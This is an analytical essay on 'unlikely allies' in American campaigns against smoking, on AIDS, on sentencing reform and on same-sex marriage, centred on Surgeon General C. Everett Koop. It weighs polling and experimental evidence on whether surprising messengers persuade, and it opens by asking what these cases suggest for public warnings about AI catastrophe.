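# Unlikely allies in the tobacco, AIDS, criminal justice and marriage equality campaigns, and what they suggest for warnings about AI

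## What an unlikely ally is and what one can do for a campaign

In May 2009 the lawyers David Boies and Theodore Olson filed a lawsuit together against Proposition 8, the ballot measure that had banned same-sex marriage in California. They had been on opposite sides of *Bush v. Gore*, the case over the 2000 presidential election. Boies had represented the Democrat, Al Gore, and Olson had won the case for George W. Bush and then served in his administration. The Los Angeles Times, in *Rival lawyers team up to appeal same-sex marriage ban in federal court*, called them "unlikely allies" and reported some scepticism about Olson's motives.

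An unlikely ally is someone who publicly supports a cause even though other people associate their party, faith, job or family with its opponents. Unlikely allies played visible parts in the American campaigns against smoking, for sentencing reform and for same-sex marriage, and in the fight over how the government should respond to AIDS.

These cases now interest people who warn of AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. Many of the best-known warnings come from computer scientists and AI company staff, and a sceptical listener can easily find a motive for them, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Laws to limit the technology would need votes from legislators who have little in common with either group. Some unexpected people have already signed public warnings, and advocates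 want to know whether recruiting more of them is worth the effort. The older campaigns are useful because their outcomes are known and, in a few cases, someone measured the messenger's effect.

### Kinds of unlikely ally

One kind of unlikely ally is an official who breaks with the politicians who backed him. C. Everett Koop, the surgeon general who campaigned against smoking in the 1980s, won confirmation with the support of Jesse Helms, a senator from tobacco-growing North Carolina (National Library of Medicine, *Tobacco, Second-Hand Smoke, and the Campaign for a Smoke-Free America*). Such an official stays in office, at least for a while, after his backers regret their choice.

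A defector criticises an industry they once worked for or profited from. Examples are the heir to a cigarette fortune and the model who posed in cigarette advertisements. Defectors usually hold no office, but they have a personal history with the industry and, sometimes, documents or first-hand knowledge.

Converts once held the opposite view and say publicly that they changed their minds. David Blankenhorn, one of the best-known opponents of same-sex marriage, reversed his position in the *New York Times* in June 2012 (Weinstein, *One of the Most Prominent Marriage Equality Critics Dramatically Recants*). Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, is a convert on crime. He told a summit of legislators, judges and prison administrators, "I was hardcore on the issue of crime," according to AlterNet's *Will the Strange Bedfellow Team of Van Jones and Newt Gingrich Push* (2015).

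Olson belonged to the opposing camp but never shared its view, so he was not the convert he appears to be. A *New York Times* profile, which the Star-Bulletin reprinted as *An unlikely champion of same-sex marriage* (2009), traced his position back to the Reagan administration, when he wrote that the Justice Department could not properly dismiss a prosecutor for being gay. Such an ally avoids the charge of opportunism, but he cannot show doubtful listeners how to change their minds, because he never had to change his own.

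The last kind of unlikely ally is a pair of former adversaries, such as Olson and Boies, or Gingrich and Van Jones, a Democratic activist who had worked in the Obama White House. Each can vouch for the other's good faith to his own side, which neither could do for himself. Olson needed this because some gay-rights supporters feared that he had taken the case in order to lose it, as the ABA Journal noted in *Why Ted Olson Agreed to Fight for Gay Marriage*. The Star-Bulletin profile reports that he proposed Boies partly to calm such suspicions.

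### Hard cases

A libertarian who favours shorter prison sentences may not fit the definition of an unlikely ally, because his position follows from his distrust of state power. The Marshall Project's *Where Right Meets Left* (2015) made roughly this point about a new coalition that included the Koch brothers, the Tea Party group FreedomWorks and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), arguing that the alliance was "not as odd as it seems". The think tank New America proposed the word "transpartisanship" for agreements in which people arrive at the same policy from their own deeply held beliefs. It distinguished this from bipartisanship, a compromise that established institutions broker. Conservatives in this account objected to prisons as big government out of control and believed that offenders could find redemption.

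The libertarian still counts as an unlikely ally if he works within the Republican coalition, however well the view fits his philosophy, because the definition depends on what other people associate with his party. A libertarian whom nobody takes for a Republican is an ally, but not an unlikely one. Unlikeliness therefore depends on the audience, so the same man may surprise a newspaper reader but not a political scientist.

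The legislator with a gay child raises a different difficulty. Senator Rob Portman of Ohio, a Republican, explained in *Gay Couples also Deserve Chance to Get Married* (2013) that he had opposed same-sex marriage until his son came out to him two years earlier. Several liberal commentators refused to give him credit because, in their view, he had shown concern for his own son but none for millions of other gay people. William Saletan replied in the Star Tribune's *On gay marriage, Rob Portman's liberal critics are wrong* (2013) that personal relationships change minds more readily than studies or rallies do. He added that Barack Obama had explained his own switch in much the same way, and nobody had called that a failure of empathy.

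Portman fits the definition, because his party and voting record tied him to the opposing camp. But the critics had a point, because a family tie gives listeners an explanation for the switch that has nothing to do with the merits of the policy. Olson had no such tie, but found that people on both sides looked for one. He said conservatives told themselves that if he had a gay relative, "we'd forgive him", while liberals assumed that he must have one.

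Some surprising messengers do not meet the definition of an unlikely ally. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, two practitioners described police chiefs, evangelical pastors and retired generals who lobbied for state-funded preschool in Mississippi. Police chiefs are surprising advocates for preschool, but they were not the ones blocking it. Their novelty and their fresh argument, that preschool would reduce later crime, were useful, but they had not switched sides.

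### The jobs

An unlikely ally can do at least five different things for a campaign.

- Persuade voters. The ally lends authority to a claim, or shows by example that a person of a certain kind can change their mind.
- Vouch to colleagues, which means assuring one's own camp that a position is compatible with membership of it. Portman did this when he borrowed a line from David Cameron, the British prime minister, who supported gay marriage because he was a conservative and not in spite of it.
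- Attract press. A quarrel inside a party makes a better story than one more statement from the usual advocates.
- Supply inside information, such as what a company knew about its product and when. Only defectors and some officials can do this.
- Cast votes. A legislator's vote counts the same whether or not anyone finds the legislator persuasive, and it matters most when it is a pivotal vote, one without which the measure would have failed.

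### Why a surprising speaker may be believed

Listeners discount what a speaker says when the speaker seems to have a motive for saying it. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook gives the examples of an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers and a celebrity paid to endorse a product. People trust both less, even though both may know the subject well. The principle owes much to work by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken in 1978, which distinguished two suspicions. A listener may suspect that the speaker's background has given them a one-sided view of the facts, or that the speaker knows better but is telling the audience what it wants to hear. A speaker who argues against their apparent interest removes both suspicions, so the listener thinks the facts may be the reason for the statement.

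Some invented numbers show why this can be a reasonable way to think. Suppose that a habitual supporter of reform would endorse 95 per cent of good bills and 80 per cent of bad ones. A listener who starts out thinking a bill is equally likely to be good or bad should be only about 54 per cent confident that it is good after hearing his endorsement. If a habitual opponent would endorse 20 per cent of good bills and 2 per cent of bad ones, his endorsement should raise the same listener's confidence to about 91 per cent. The same principle underlies Randall Calvert's formal model of biased advisers, in which advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's known leaning. It also helps explain the quarrel over Portman, because if a father would support his son's right to marry whatever the merits of the policy, his support is weaker evidence of those merits.

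In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) tested the idea by showing Americans news stories in May 2010 about the rumour that Obama's health care law would require elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with officials. Some read only the rumour. Others also read a correction from medical and retirement associations, and for some of these he added a quotation debunking the rumour from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. Both politicians had helped to draft the provision. Of all participants who saw the Republican's correction, 58 per cent rejected the rumour, compared with 50 per cent of a control group that read nothing. The corrections worked mainly on people who would otherwise have answered "not sure".

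Berinsky concludes that the unlikely source is the most effective one, but his evidence supports that ranking less strongly than he suggests. Among attentive readers, the Republican's correction produced the highest rate of rejection, but the difference between it and the Democrat's was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), and the two quotations differed in wording as well as in party. When he questioned attentive readers again about a week later, rejection in the Republican group had dropped by about ten points and the differences among the groups were no longer significant.

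### Elite cues

Unlikely allies may also persuade through elite cues, which are signals from leaders that followers use to decide what to think about an issue. Few voters have read a sentencing bill, but many know which politicians they usually agree with. Cues work because followers see the leader as one of their own, and they require no argument or sacrifice from the leader. Discounting, by contrast, depends on a speaker's apparent motives and can affect listeners in any party. A Republican who supports a Democratic cause may therefore persuade Republicans through a cue and Democrats by speaking against apparent interest. In Berinsky's experiment, the Republican's correction was the most effective among Democrats too. Elite cues can't explain that result, but the partisan subgroups were too small to settle the matter.

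Cues vary widely in strength. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to find out why. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This suggests that a leader's cue matters most while the public still knows little about the proposal. Americans had been arguing about same-sex marriage for years when Obama endorsed it in May 2012, and the Pew Research Center (2012) detected no significant effect on overall opinion. In its April survey, 47 per cent were in favour and 43 per cent opposed; in its June and July surveys, the figures were 48 and 44.

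### Success at one job is no evidence of success at another

Portman's case shows that an ally can do one of these jobs without doing the others. He made news simply by being the first Republican senator to endorse same-sex marriage. But his approval among Republican voters in Ohio fell from 63 to 57 per cent and their disapproval rose from 8 to 21 per cent, according to the Toledo Blade's *Portman's numbers drop among Republicans, latest poll shows* (2013). The pollster saw little impact among independents, but that understates a shift from 47 per cent approving and 23 per cent disapproving to 43 and 35. In the same poll, Ohio voters favoured same-sex marriage by 48 to 44 per cent, after narrowly opposing it in December, but the figures don't show that Portman caused the change. He also didn't support every tactic of the cause he had joined. His article warned against an expansive court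 ruling, which was what Olson and Boies were seeking.

Koop won over some liberal critics and lost some supporters when he recommended sex education and condoms against AIDS. Former critics such as Congressman Henry Waxman said that they had misjudged him, Time reported in a profile of the period. Eleven of the original sponsors of a dinner in his honour boycotted it, including the presidential contenders Robert Dole and Jack Kemp. An ally in that position can still address the nation, but he is poorly placed to reassure the supporters he has just lost.

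Press coverage of an unlikely ally is easy to mistake for a change in the ally's party. Baum and Groeling (2008), in *Shot by the Messenger*, start from earlier findings that news media tend to ignore harmony within a party and give prominence to its disputes, above all in the governing party. Their experiment and national survey on the Iraq War indicate that this attention can matter, since statements that hurt the speaker's own party moved opinion more than self-serving ones did. But Groeling and Baum (2009), in *Journalists’ Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations*, also showed that the evening news heavily over-represented criticism of a president by his own party. Both studies concern foreign policy. If domestic reporting works the same way, one dissenting senator can get a week of prominent coverage even if no one else in the party has changed position.

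### A short timeline

The dates for smoking and AIDS up to 1988 come from the National Library of Medicine's histories, including *AIDS, the Surgeon General, and the Politics of Public Health*, and from its biographical note on Koop.

| Date | Campaign | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | Smoking | Surgeon General Luther Terry reports that men who smoke die at higher rates from heart disease, lung disease and cancer |
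| 1976 | Criminal justice | Charles Colson, a former Nixon aide who had served time in prison, founds the evangelical ministry Prison Fellowship |
| June 1981 | AIDS | The Centers for Disease Control reports the first five cases |
| November 1981 | Smoking, AIDS | Koop takes office as surgeon general |
| 1986 | Smoking, AIDS | Koop publishes reports on AIDS (22 October) and on second-hand smoke |
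| May 1988 | AIDS | Koop mails a brochure to all 107 million American households |
| November 1998 | Smoking | The largest cigarette companies settle with 46 states |
| 2007 | Criminal justice | Texas legislators pay for treatment programmes in place of new prisons |
| November 2008 | Marriage | California voters pass Proposition 8 |
| May 2009 | Marriage | Olson and Boies file their lawsuit |
| March 2013 | Marriage | Portman announces his change of position |
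| February 2015 | Criminal justice | Koch Industries and the ACLU join the new Coalition for Public Safety |
| June 2015 | Marriage | The Supreme Court legalises same-sex marriage nationwide |
| December 2018 | Criminal justice | Donald Trump signs the First Step Act, which shortens some federal sentences |

Both of the more recent campaigns are still unsettled. In 2025, fourteen groups from across the political spectrum approved shared principles for criminal justice reform (Princeton SPIA, *Princeton's Udi Ofer is choreographing a rare consensus across partisan lines*, 2025). Support for same-sex marriage, however, has fallen from 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 to about 65 per cent in Gallup's latest poll (Fortune, 2026). Most of the loss is among Republicans, the people Olson and Portman were best placed to reach.

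## C. Everett Koop's appointment and his campaign against smoking

C. Everett Koop was a children's surgeon who had never held high public office. For 35 years he led paediatric surgery at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where he separated conjoined twins in 1974 and helped set up an intensive care unit for newborn surgical patients. He was also an evangelical Christian and one of the country's best-known opponents of abortion. He had sat on the boards of the National Right to Life Committee and two similar groups, and had made the anti-abortion film *Whatever Happened to the Human Race?* with the theologian Francis Schaeffer.

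Ronald Reagan picked Koop for surgeon general in early 1981. Conservatives expected him to use the national platform to campaign against abortion, and liberals feared he would, according to Bioethics Today's *Immortal Surgeon General*. Smoking played little part in the fight that followed.

### The confirmation

By law, the surgeon general had to belong to the commissioned corps of the Public Health Service, which could not admit anyone aged 64 or over. Koop was 64 and had never belonged to it. Jesse Helms sponsored an amendment to lift the age limit for this one job, and the Senate attached it to a bill about credit cards. The Congressional Record shows that when the House debated the amendment on 20 May 1981, Jack Kemp praised Koop at length, while Henry Waxman objected to changing the law for one man without a proper committee hearing. Romano Mazzoli, a Democrat from Kentucky, another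 tobacco state, supported the amendment and said that the House would probably not be having the debate if Koop had kept quiet about abortion.

Waxman had already held a hearing on the amendment in April. In the health department's summary, *Hearing on the Surgeon General (Dr. Koop) Amendment*, Sopper (1981) complained that the first four witnesses had turned it into a hearing on Koop's character. They included representatives of a women's health group and the National Gay Health Coalition. Waxman himself criticised Koop's positions on abortion and gay rights.

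The American Public Health Association objected for a different reason. In *Testimony Before Subcommittee on Health and the Environment*, its director, McBeath (1981), said the association was opposing a candidate for the first time in more than a century and called Koop "almost uniquely unqualified". He argued that a surgeon treats one sick patient at a time, whereas public health tries to prevent disease in whole populations and needs training in subjects such as epidemiology and statistics. He also worried that the public would stop trusting reports issued under the surgeon general's name, and his first example was smoking.

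The opposition had weakened by the time the Senate committee met in the autumn. Christianity Today's *Koop's Opposition Fades at Senate Committee Hearing* (1981) reported that twelve of the fourteen witnesses spoke for Koop. One of the twelve was an unlikely ally, Richard Wood, who chaired the hospital's board of managers. Wood had been active in Planned Parenthood for 30 years and disagreed with Koop about abortion, but he testified that Koop had never imposed his views on colleagues. Koop promised not to use the office "as a pulpit for ideology". The Senate confirmed him on 16 November by 68 votes to 24, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 379* (1981), and he took the oath in January.

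Koop had no record of campaigning against smoking when he became Surgeon General. According to the National Library of Medicine, he smoked an occasional pipe until the early 1970s and became angry with the tobacco industry only when he studied its advertising and lobbying to present his first report. The tobacco-state legislators who backed him had no obvious reason to expect him to oppose the industry.

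### What the office could do

As surgeon general, Koop had three tools against smoking: the annual report on smoking that Congress required, testimony to congressional committees, and the press. He could not ban a product, tax it or regulate its sale.

Koop used his first report on smoking to win over the press. In *Release of 1982 Report on Health Consequences of Smoking*, he later recalled that reporters had been hostile throughout his confirmation fight and that the press conference of 22 February 1982 changed their minds. The report attributed 30 per cent of all cancer deaths to smoking. It had been due in 1981 but was delayed until he took office, so its findings would probably have come out under another surgeon general too. Koop's contribution was the presentation. He rehearsed for days with advisers who tried to guess the questions, and he admitted anyone with a press pass, including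 writers for the tobacco industry's own publications. By his account, these press conferences grew into the largest in Washington.

Two weeks later Koop reached the limits of his authority. Congress was considering bills to replace the single general warning on cigarette packets with a rotating set of specific ones. Walton (1982) reported in *Health Experts Claim Better Warnings* that the tobacco and advertising industries opposed the bills, and that other critics argued people already knew enough about the dangers. On 5 March Koop and Edward Brandt, the assistant secretary for health, testified in favour. Casey (1982), the president of the American Lung Association, wrote in a letter of protest to Reagan that the administration had changed its position less than a week after the hearing. The cardiologist Schoenberger (1982) told Reagan that he was "concerned and puzzled", because many smokers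 still did not know which diseases they were risking.

Koop kept arguing for the labels after the White House stopped supporting them. In 1984 the U.S. Congress required four rotating warnings, each headed "Surgeon General's Warning". The first named lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema. The law was a victory for Koop over his own administration, although health charities had also lobbied for the labels and the decision was made by Congress.

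In July 1986 the White House chief of staff, Donald Regan, stopped Koop from testifying for a ban on tobacco advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Koop also failed to persuade the Defense Department to end cigarette discounts for soldiers. He did argue for advertising limits before a House subcommittee in September 1989, near the end of his time in office, but said the views were his own and not the administration's. Critics of a ban pointed out that no rigorous study had proved that advertising increases smoking. In *Statement of C. Everett Koop, M.D., Sc.D* (1989), Koop replied that no such study was likely to appear and that the industry should have to prove that advertising does not increase smoking, since its product killed 390,000 Americans a year.

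### Second-hand smoke and addiction

In a speech in May 1984, Koop called for a smoke-free society by 2000, when children then starting school would graduate. He had shown the speech to only a handful of advisers because he feared that his superiors would stop it. He asked smokers to quit voluntarily and non-smokers to insist on clean air, but he did not propose prohibition.

Koop's appeal to non-smokers changed the politics of smoking. As long as smoking seemed to hurt only the smoker, a conservative could defend it as a private choice, and a non-smoker had no particular reason to care. Koop's 1986 report, *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Smoking*, treated other people's smoke as a measurable health risk, especially to children. Someone who believed in leaving adults alone could now support an office smoking ban, because the person at the next desk had not chosen to smoke. The argument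 also had many potential supporters, since about 71 per cent of American adults did not smoke in 1987, and Koop spoke proudly of a "militant army" of non-smokers.

According to the National Library of Medicine, Koop's 1986 report gave scientific credibility and political impetus to state and local smoking bans, though restrictions predated it. In 1985, NZPA-AP's *Lonely future forecast for U.S. smoker* reported that almost all states already had some restrictions, and Koop himself credited a "grassroots movement". Koop gave local campaigners a federal document to show city councils.

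In *Government health officials involved in efforts to censor dissenting scientific viewpoints*, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the health department to formally investigate Koop and his staff. It accused them of trying to silence independent scientists who took a different view of second-hand smoke. In 1988 Helms, who had rewritten the law to get Koop the job, also called for an official investigation of him.

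The report of May 1988 undermined the other half of the private-choice defence. It concluded that nicotine is addictive in the way that heroin and cocaine are, and an addicted smoker does not choose freely each time he lights a cigarette. The Associated Press' *Surgeon Gen. Declares Nicotine Is Addictive* reported that the finding surprised no researchers, because Koop had organised existing studies rather than producing new ones. He used the occasion to ask for a warning label about addiction, licences for shops that sold tobacco, and limits on vending machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tougher Laws on Tobacco Sale to Minors Urged*.

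The country did not become smoke-free by 2000, and progress was weakest among the young people Koop had built the goal around. The share of high school seniors who smoked daily stayed level from 1984 to 1993, according to the CDC's *Surveillance for Selected Tobacco-Use Behaviors*.

### How unexpected he was

By the time Koop took office, the public expected a surgeon general to warn against smoking. Hugh Cumming had warned young women about it in 1929, and in 1959 Leroy Burney had called it the main cause of the rise in lung cancer, according to the CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014). Luther Terry's 1964 report made the case in full. Later in the 1960s, his successor, William Stewart, told a North Carolina audience that the link between smoking and health was "no longer debatable". Tobacco growers were furious, according to the industry digest *Smoking and health a potpourri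 of industry thought*. Nearly 50,000 studies on smoking had been published by the time Koop arrived.

Koop's position on the science therefore did not go against his own interests. Any competent surgeon general would have said the same, so a careful listener should not have found the claim more credible because it came from a friend of Helms. Koop was also not a convert, since he had never defended tobacco.

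Koop went surprisingly far. He attacked the tobacco companies by name, contradicted the White House and opposed the interests of senators who had helped him. The consumer group Public Citizen ranked him and Joseph Califano, health secretary under Jimmy Carter, as the two most effective opponents of tobacco in the executive branch over two decades. Califano lost his post partly because of his stand, but Reagan nominated Koop for a second term, during which he also took on AIDS. Koop's standing with anti-abortion voters may have made him harder to fire, though that is a guess. If so, his conservative credentials helped the campaign by keeping him in the job, whether or not they persuaded any smokers.

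### How much of the decline was his

The National Library of Medicine credits Koop's warnings with helping to reduce smoking from 33 per cent of the population in 1981 to 26 per cent in 1989. But smoking had been falling since the 1960s, so the useful comparison is between the rates of decline before and during his tenure. The CDC's *Percentage of adults who were current, former, or never smokers* provides the federal survey data for this comparison.

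| Period | Adults who smoked, start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1970 | 42.4% to 37.4% | 1.0 points |
| 1970–1980 | 37.4% to 33.2% | 0.4 points |
| 1980–1987 | 33.2% to 28.8% | 0.6 points |
| 1987–1990 | 28.8% to 25.5% | 1.1 points |
| 1990–1997 | 25.5% to 24.7% | 0.1 points |

From 1965 to 1980, the adult smoking rate fell by 0.61 percentage points a year. From 1980 to 1990, the survey years that best bracket Koop's term, it fell by 0.77 points a year. If the earlier pace had continued, 27.1 per cent of adults would have smoked in 1990, but the survey found 25.5 per cent. The acceleration therefore accounts for about 1.6 points of the decade's 7.7-point fall, or about a fifth. On the library's figures, the earlier pace would account for 4.9 of the 7 points and the acceleration for the other 2.1.

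A difference of 1.6 points represents about 2.8 million adults, but it is uncertain because the survey's margin of error is up to 1.2 points in any year and the 1980 sample was unusually small, at 10,342 people. The acceleration would disappear if the true 1980 figure were 1.2 points lower than the published one, and would more than double if it were 1.2 points higher. The unexplained part also rises to 3.5 points if the baseline is the slower decline of the 1970s alone.

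The timing of the decline in smoking is mixed evidence that Koop's campaign worked. In the seven years to 1987, which included the new labels and the smoke-free campaign, smoking fell at almost exactly the same rate as before. Nearly all the acceleration came between 1987 and 1990, just after his report on second-hand smoke and around the time of his report on addiction. After he left, the decline almost stopped. This pattern is consistent with his later reports having worked, but other things changed in the same three years. The CDC's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults* suggested that higher cigarette prices, lower social acceptance and greater awareness of the dangers of active and passive smoking might all have contributed. Koop and many others worked on the last two, but he did not set prices. In California, for example, voters approved a higher cigarette tax, Proposition 99, in 1988.

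The CDC also raised the possibility that smokers had become less willing to admit to the habit. Cigarette consumption provides a useful check because the estimates rest largely on tax records, not interviews. Annual consumption per adult fell by about 28 cigarettes a year between its peak in 1963 and 1981, and then by about 108 a year from 1981 to 1993, according to the later figures in CancerNetwork's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults*. The decline therefore sped up in the 1980s, and by more than the survey of smokers suggests. This was partly because people who kept smoking smoked less, averaging 21 cigarettes a day in 1980 and 18 in 1991. Workplace restrictions and higher prices could both have had that effect.

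The calculation could also understate Koop's effect, because it assumes that the earlier decline would have continued without him. It might have slowed once the people who found it easiest to quit had done so, in which case the campaigns of the 1980s accounted for more than 1.6 points. But Koop would share the credit with health charities, local councils and the staff who compiled the reports. The part that depended on his being a conservative, rather than an energetic surgeon general of any politics, must be smaller still.

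## Koop's AIDS report and the mailing to every household

Koop said roughly what any surgeon general would have said about smoking, but his conservative backers had good reason to think he would never take the positions he took on AIDS. He disapproved of homosexuality on religious grounds. When the White House finally wanted a report on the epidemic, officials expected him to stress sexual morality, but he stressed condoms and sex education.

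### Kept away from AIDS

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that disables the immune system. The virus spreads through sex, shared needles and infected blood, and from mother to child. The first reported cases appeared in June 1981, during Koop's fight for confirmation, and for the next four years he had almost no part in the government's response. Edward Brandt, who had testified alongside Koop for stronger cigarette labels, set up a task force on AIDS in 1983 and left Koop off it until 1985. Brandt's office told journalists before press conferences not to ask the surgeon general about AIDS, according to the National Library of Medicine.

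In *The Early Days of AIDS, as I Remember Them*, Koop attributed this to departmental politics that he never fully understood. The National Library of Medicine's *The AIDS Epidemic* suggests the reason was that Reagan's domestic advisers feared discussing AIDS would draw the administration into explicit debates about sex and drugs and alienate mainstream voters. By the summer of 1985 the country had nearly 12,000 reported cases, and about half of those patients had died.

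On 5 February 1986 Reagan visited the health department and announced that he was asking the surgeon general for a special report on AIDS. Koop never received a formal request and later said it was lucky he had been in the room. The historian Brier writes in *Infectious Ideas* (2009) that senior officials thought Koop was the perfect author because they expected him to promote marriage.

### Getting the report past the White House

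Koop believed the usual clearance process would ruin anything he wrote. Otis Bowen, the new health secretary and himself a physician, let him write the report on his own authority. Koop then consulted 26 organisations, from the U.S. Catholic Conference to the National Coalition of Black Lesbians and Gays. He didn't want any of them to complain afterwards that he had not informed them.

Some of Koop's most useful evidence came from the National Hemophilia Foundation. Many people with haemophilia had caught HIV from the blood products that help their blood clot, and researchers had studied 600 of their families. Relatives had kissed the patients and shared their razors, and 7 per cent had shared toothbrushes, without catching the virus. Most Americans were therefore in no danger from an infected colleague or classmate, which removed the main medical argument for isolating people with AIDS.

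Koop wrote the drafts at a stand-up desk in his basement. After the sixteenth, he showed the text to Anthony Fauci, who led AIDS research at the National Institutes of Health. Finally, the report had to get past the Domestic Policy Council, a committee of cabinet members, and Koop expected them to criticize it in detail. He had planned a cheap brochure but ordered a thousand copies on glossy paper with a silver seal, so that members who disliked spending money would hesitate to demand a reprint. He also numbered the copies and collected them at the end of the meeting, saying he was worried about leaks.

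The council hardly discussed the report, and by Koop's account nobody at the meeting had taken in its contents. The White House had therefore let the report through without agreeing to it, and the argument Koop had avoided began after he released it on 22 October 1986.

### What Koop recommended

In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Surgeon General's Report on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome*, Koop explained that there was no cure or vaccine, so only changes in behaviour could stop the epidemic. He wrote that the surest protection was a faithful relationship with one uninfected partner, and that anyone whose partner was or might be infected should use a condom every time. He opposed all illicit drug use but told people who would keep injecting drugs to use a new needle.

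Koop wrote that education about AIDS should start "at the lowest grade possible" and that sex education had to cover both heterosexual and homosexual relationships. When he presented the report, he specified the third grade, when children are about eight.

Koop opposed compulsory blood tests mainly for practical reasons. The test detected antibodies, which usually appear between two weeks and three months after infection, so it would miss people infected recently and give them false confidence. In later speeches he added that compulsory testing would produce many false positives and drive the people most at risk away from doctors. His report put the number of infected Americans at about 1.5 million. If the test wrongly flagged one healthy person in 200, a rate invented here for illustration, testing the whole population of roughly 240 million would produce about 1.2 million false alarms,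 nearly as many as the real infections.

Koop saw no role for quarantine against a disease that did not spread by casual contact. He made an exception for people who knowingly went on exposing others, and said local authorities should deal with them case by case. He also dismissed proposals to mark carriers with a visible sign. He still gave a good deal of conservative advice in the report, such as telling teenagers to say no to sex, and he suggested that AIDS might end the sexual revolution.

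### The defence and the attacks

Koop presented his position as a consequence of his faith, writing in his memoirs that it was "dictated by scientific integrity and Christian compassion". He had spent his career on people too weak to defend themselves, and he counted people with AIDS among them, along with disabled newborns and unborn children. He pointed out to conservatives that medicine and traditional morality both recommended abstinence and monogamy, and he said that he never mentioned condoms without mentioning those first. But he also had to advise people who would choose neither. Koop (1987) told a banquet of evangelical publishers that he was an evangelical himself.

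Koop was vouching, and that depended on his not having changed sides. Liberals and conservatives both thought he had, but he insisted he hadn't.

His defence did not satisfy the leaders of the religious right. Phyllis Schlafly, who led the conservative group Eagle Forum, said the report looked as if the "Gay Task Force" had edited it. She also accused Koop of wanting to teach third-graders "safe sodomy", according to Canyonwalker Connections' *C. Everett Koop, a Hero During the AIDS Crisis*. That charge was an exaggeration, since the report called for early education but set out no lessons for particular ages. Koop answered that his job was to save lives, not to make Schlafly happy. The Washington Times, a conservative newspaper, told him to shape up or resign, according to Glastris's *Warning*.

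Officials inside the administration objected too. William Bennett, the education secretary, wrote an angry letter to Gary Bauer, Reagan's chief domestic policy adviser, calling parts of one of Koop's speeches "straight homosexual propaganda". Robert Sweet, a White House aide on education, complained that Koop promoted condoms when he should have promoted fidelity, chastity and sex within marriage. Sweet's objection was the more serious one, because government advice on condoms could suggest official approval of the behaviour that made them necessary. Koop replied that many people would behave that way with or without approval. Bauer had an aide investigate the groups Koop had consulted, and he tried to block a reprint unless Koop took out the discussion of condoms, which Koop refused to do.

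Meanwhile, Koop gained support from people who had once opposed him. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had led the Senate opposition to his appointment, applauded his work on AIDS. Gil Gerald, the director of the National Coalition of Black Lesbians and Gays, wrote to Koop that the report "exceeded our expectations" and promised to promote its recommendations.

### Congress orders a mailing

Koop told a congressional committee that he was disappointed that the United States had not sent information to every home, as some other countries had done. In December 1987 Congress ordered the CDC to do it by the end of June 1988. Legislators thought the health department had been slow, so they exempted the brochure from clearance by the CDC's parent agencies. James Mason, the CDC's director, consulted senior officials anyway. According to Davis, in *Understanding AIDS*, Mason expected them to worry about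 explicit language and about who would endorse the brochure.

The CDC tested both questions in advance. Focus groups found euphemisms such as "bodily fluids" confusing and wanted plain words, which calmed the officials. The researchers also tested four possible signatories: Koop, Bowen, Reagan and Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health. Koop and Reagan rated highest, and participants found Koop more credible on medical questions because he was a physician.

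Koop (1988), in *The AIDS Brochure and the National Mailing*, recalled Bowen telling him that the groups were "overwhelmingly" in favour of the surgeon general. Davis describes a closer result but gives no figures. Participants said they favoured Koop because he was a physician. Bowen was a physician too and scored lower, so Koop's fame probably helped. Nothing in Davis's account suggests that people trusted Koop more because he was a conservative.

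Koop and Davis also disagree about who wrote the brochure. Koop credited his own small staff and a public relations firm. Davis said the CDC ran the drafting and that Koop joined late and asked for changes that took four days of intensive work. If Davis is right, Koop's largest contribution to the mailing was his name and his photograph on the cover.

### Who received it and who read it

Published figures for the number of copies differ because they cover different things. The Postal Service delivered about 107 million English copies to homes and residential post office boxes, according to The Global Health Chronicles' *Understanding AIDS*. The CDC printed and distributed about 126 million in all, including Spanish copies and special mailings to prisons, homeless shelters and the armed forces. The figure of 20 million sometimes cited refers to Koop's 1986 report. The project cost $25.5 million,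 or about 20 cents a copy.

Far fewer people remembered getting the brochure than the delivery figures suggest. In *Public Acceptance of the Surgeon General's Brochure on AIDS*, Gerbert and Maguire describe telephone interviews with 2,000 adults in July and August 1988, half of them in the nine metropolitan areas with the most AIDS. After weighting the answers to match the population, they found that 59 per cent recalled receiving it. The federal health interview survey found 63 per cent. The IPUMS record of that survey's questionnaire shows that interviewers held up a copy, which may have jogged some memories. Davis estimates that only about 11 per cent of people never received a copy and that another 29 per cent had forgotten it or lived with someone else who received it.

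Of those who remembered the brochure, 87 per cent told Gerbert and Maguire they had read at least some of it. The figure was 79 per cent in the government survey and 82 per cent in Gallup's. Officials had feared that explicit language would cause offence, but only 2 per cent said any part had offended them, and 85 per cent thought the brochure was a good use of public money. Recall was 50 per cent in the cities with the most AIDS, lower than elsewhere. Black respondents were less likely than white ones to remember the brochure but more likely to have read all or almost all of it.

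Every household got the same brochure with the same signature, so these surveys can't show how another messenger would have done. Gerbert and Maguire reported their results by age, sex, race, education and income, but not by party or religion. Their figures don't show whether Koop's name reassured conservative or evangelical readers, the effect one would most expect from an unlikely ally.

### What the public learned

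The national AIDS hotline received 270,902 calls between 26 May and 30 June, up 251 per cent compared with March and April. The calls equalled only about a quarter of one per cent of households, whereas experts had predicted that 1 to 6 per cent of recipients would call or write. The CDC was partly responsible for the low response, because it had made the hotline's phone number less conspicuous for fear of being overwhelmed.

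The health interview survey also found that the share of adults who knew that a virus causes AIDS rose from 58 to 64 per cent between May–June and August 1988. The share who knew that an infected person can look and feel healthy rose from 42 to 47 per cent. Only about half of adults had read any of the brochure, so if it caused all of both increases, about one reader in eight learned the first fact from it and one in ten the second. These are upper estimates, because the CDC was also running a publicity campaign, and television stations gave about $5 million of free airtime to announcements by Koop and other officials.

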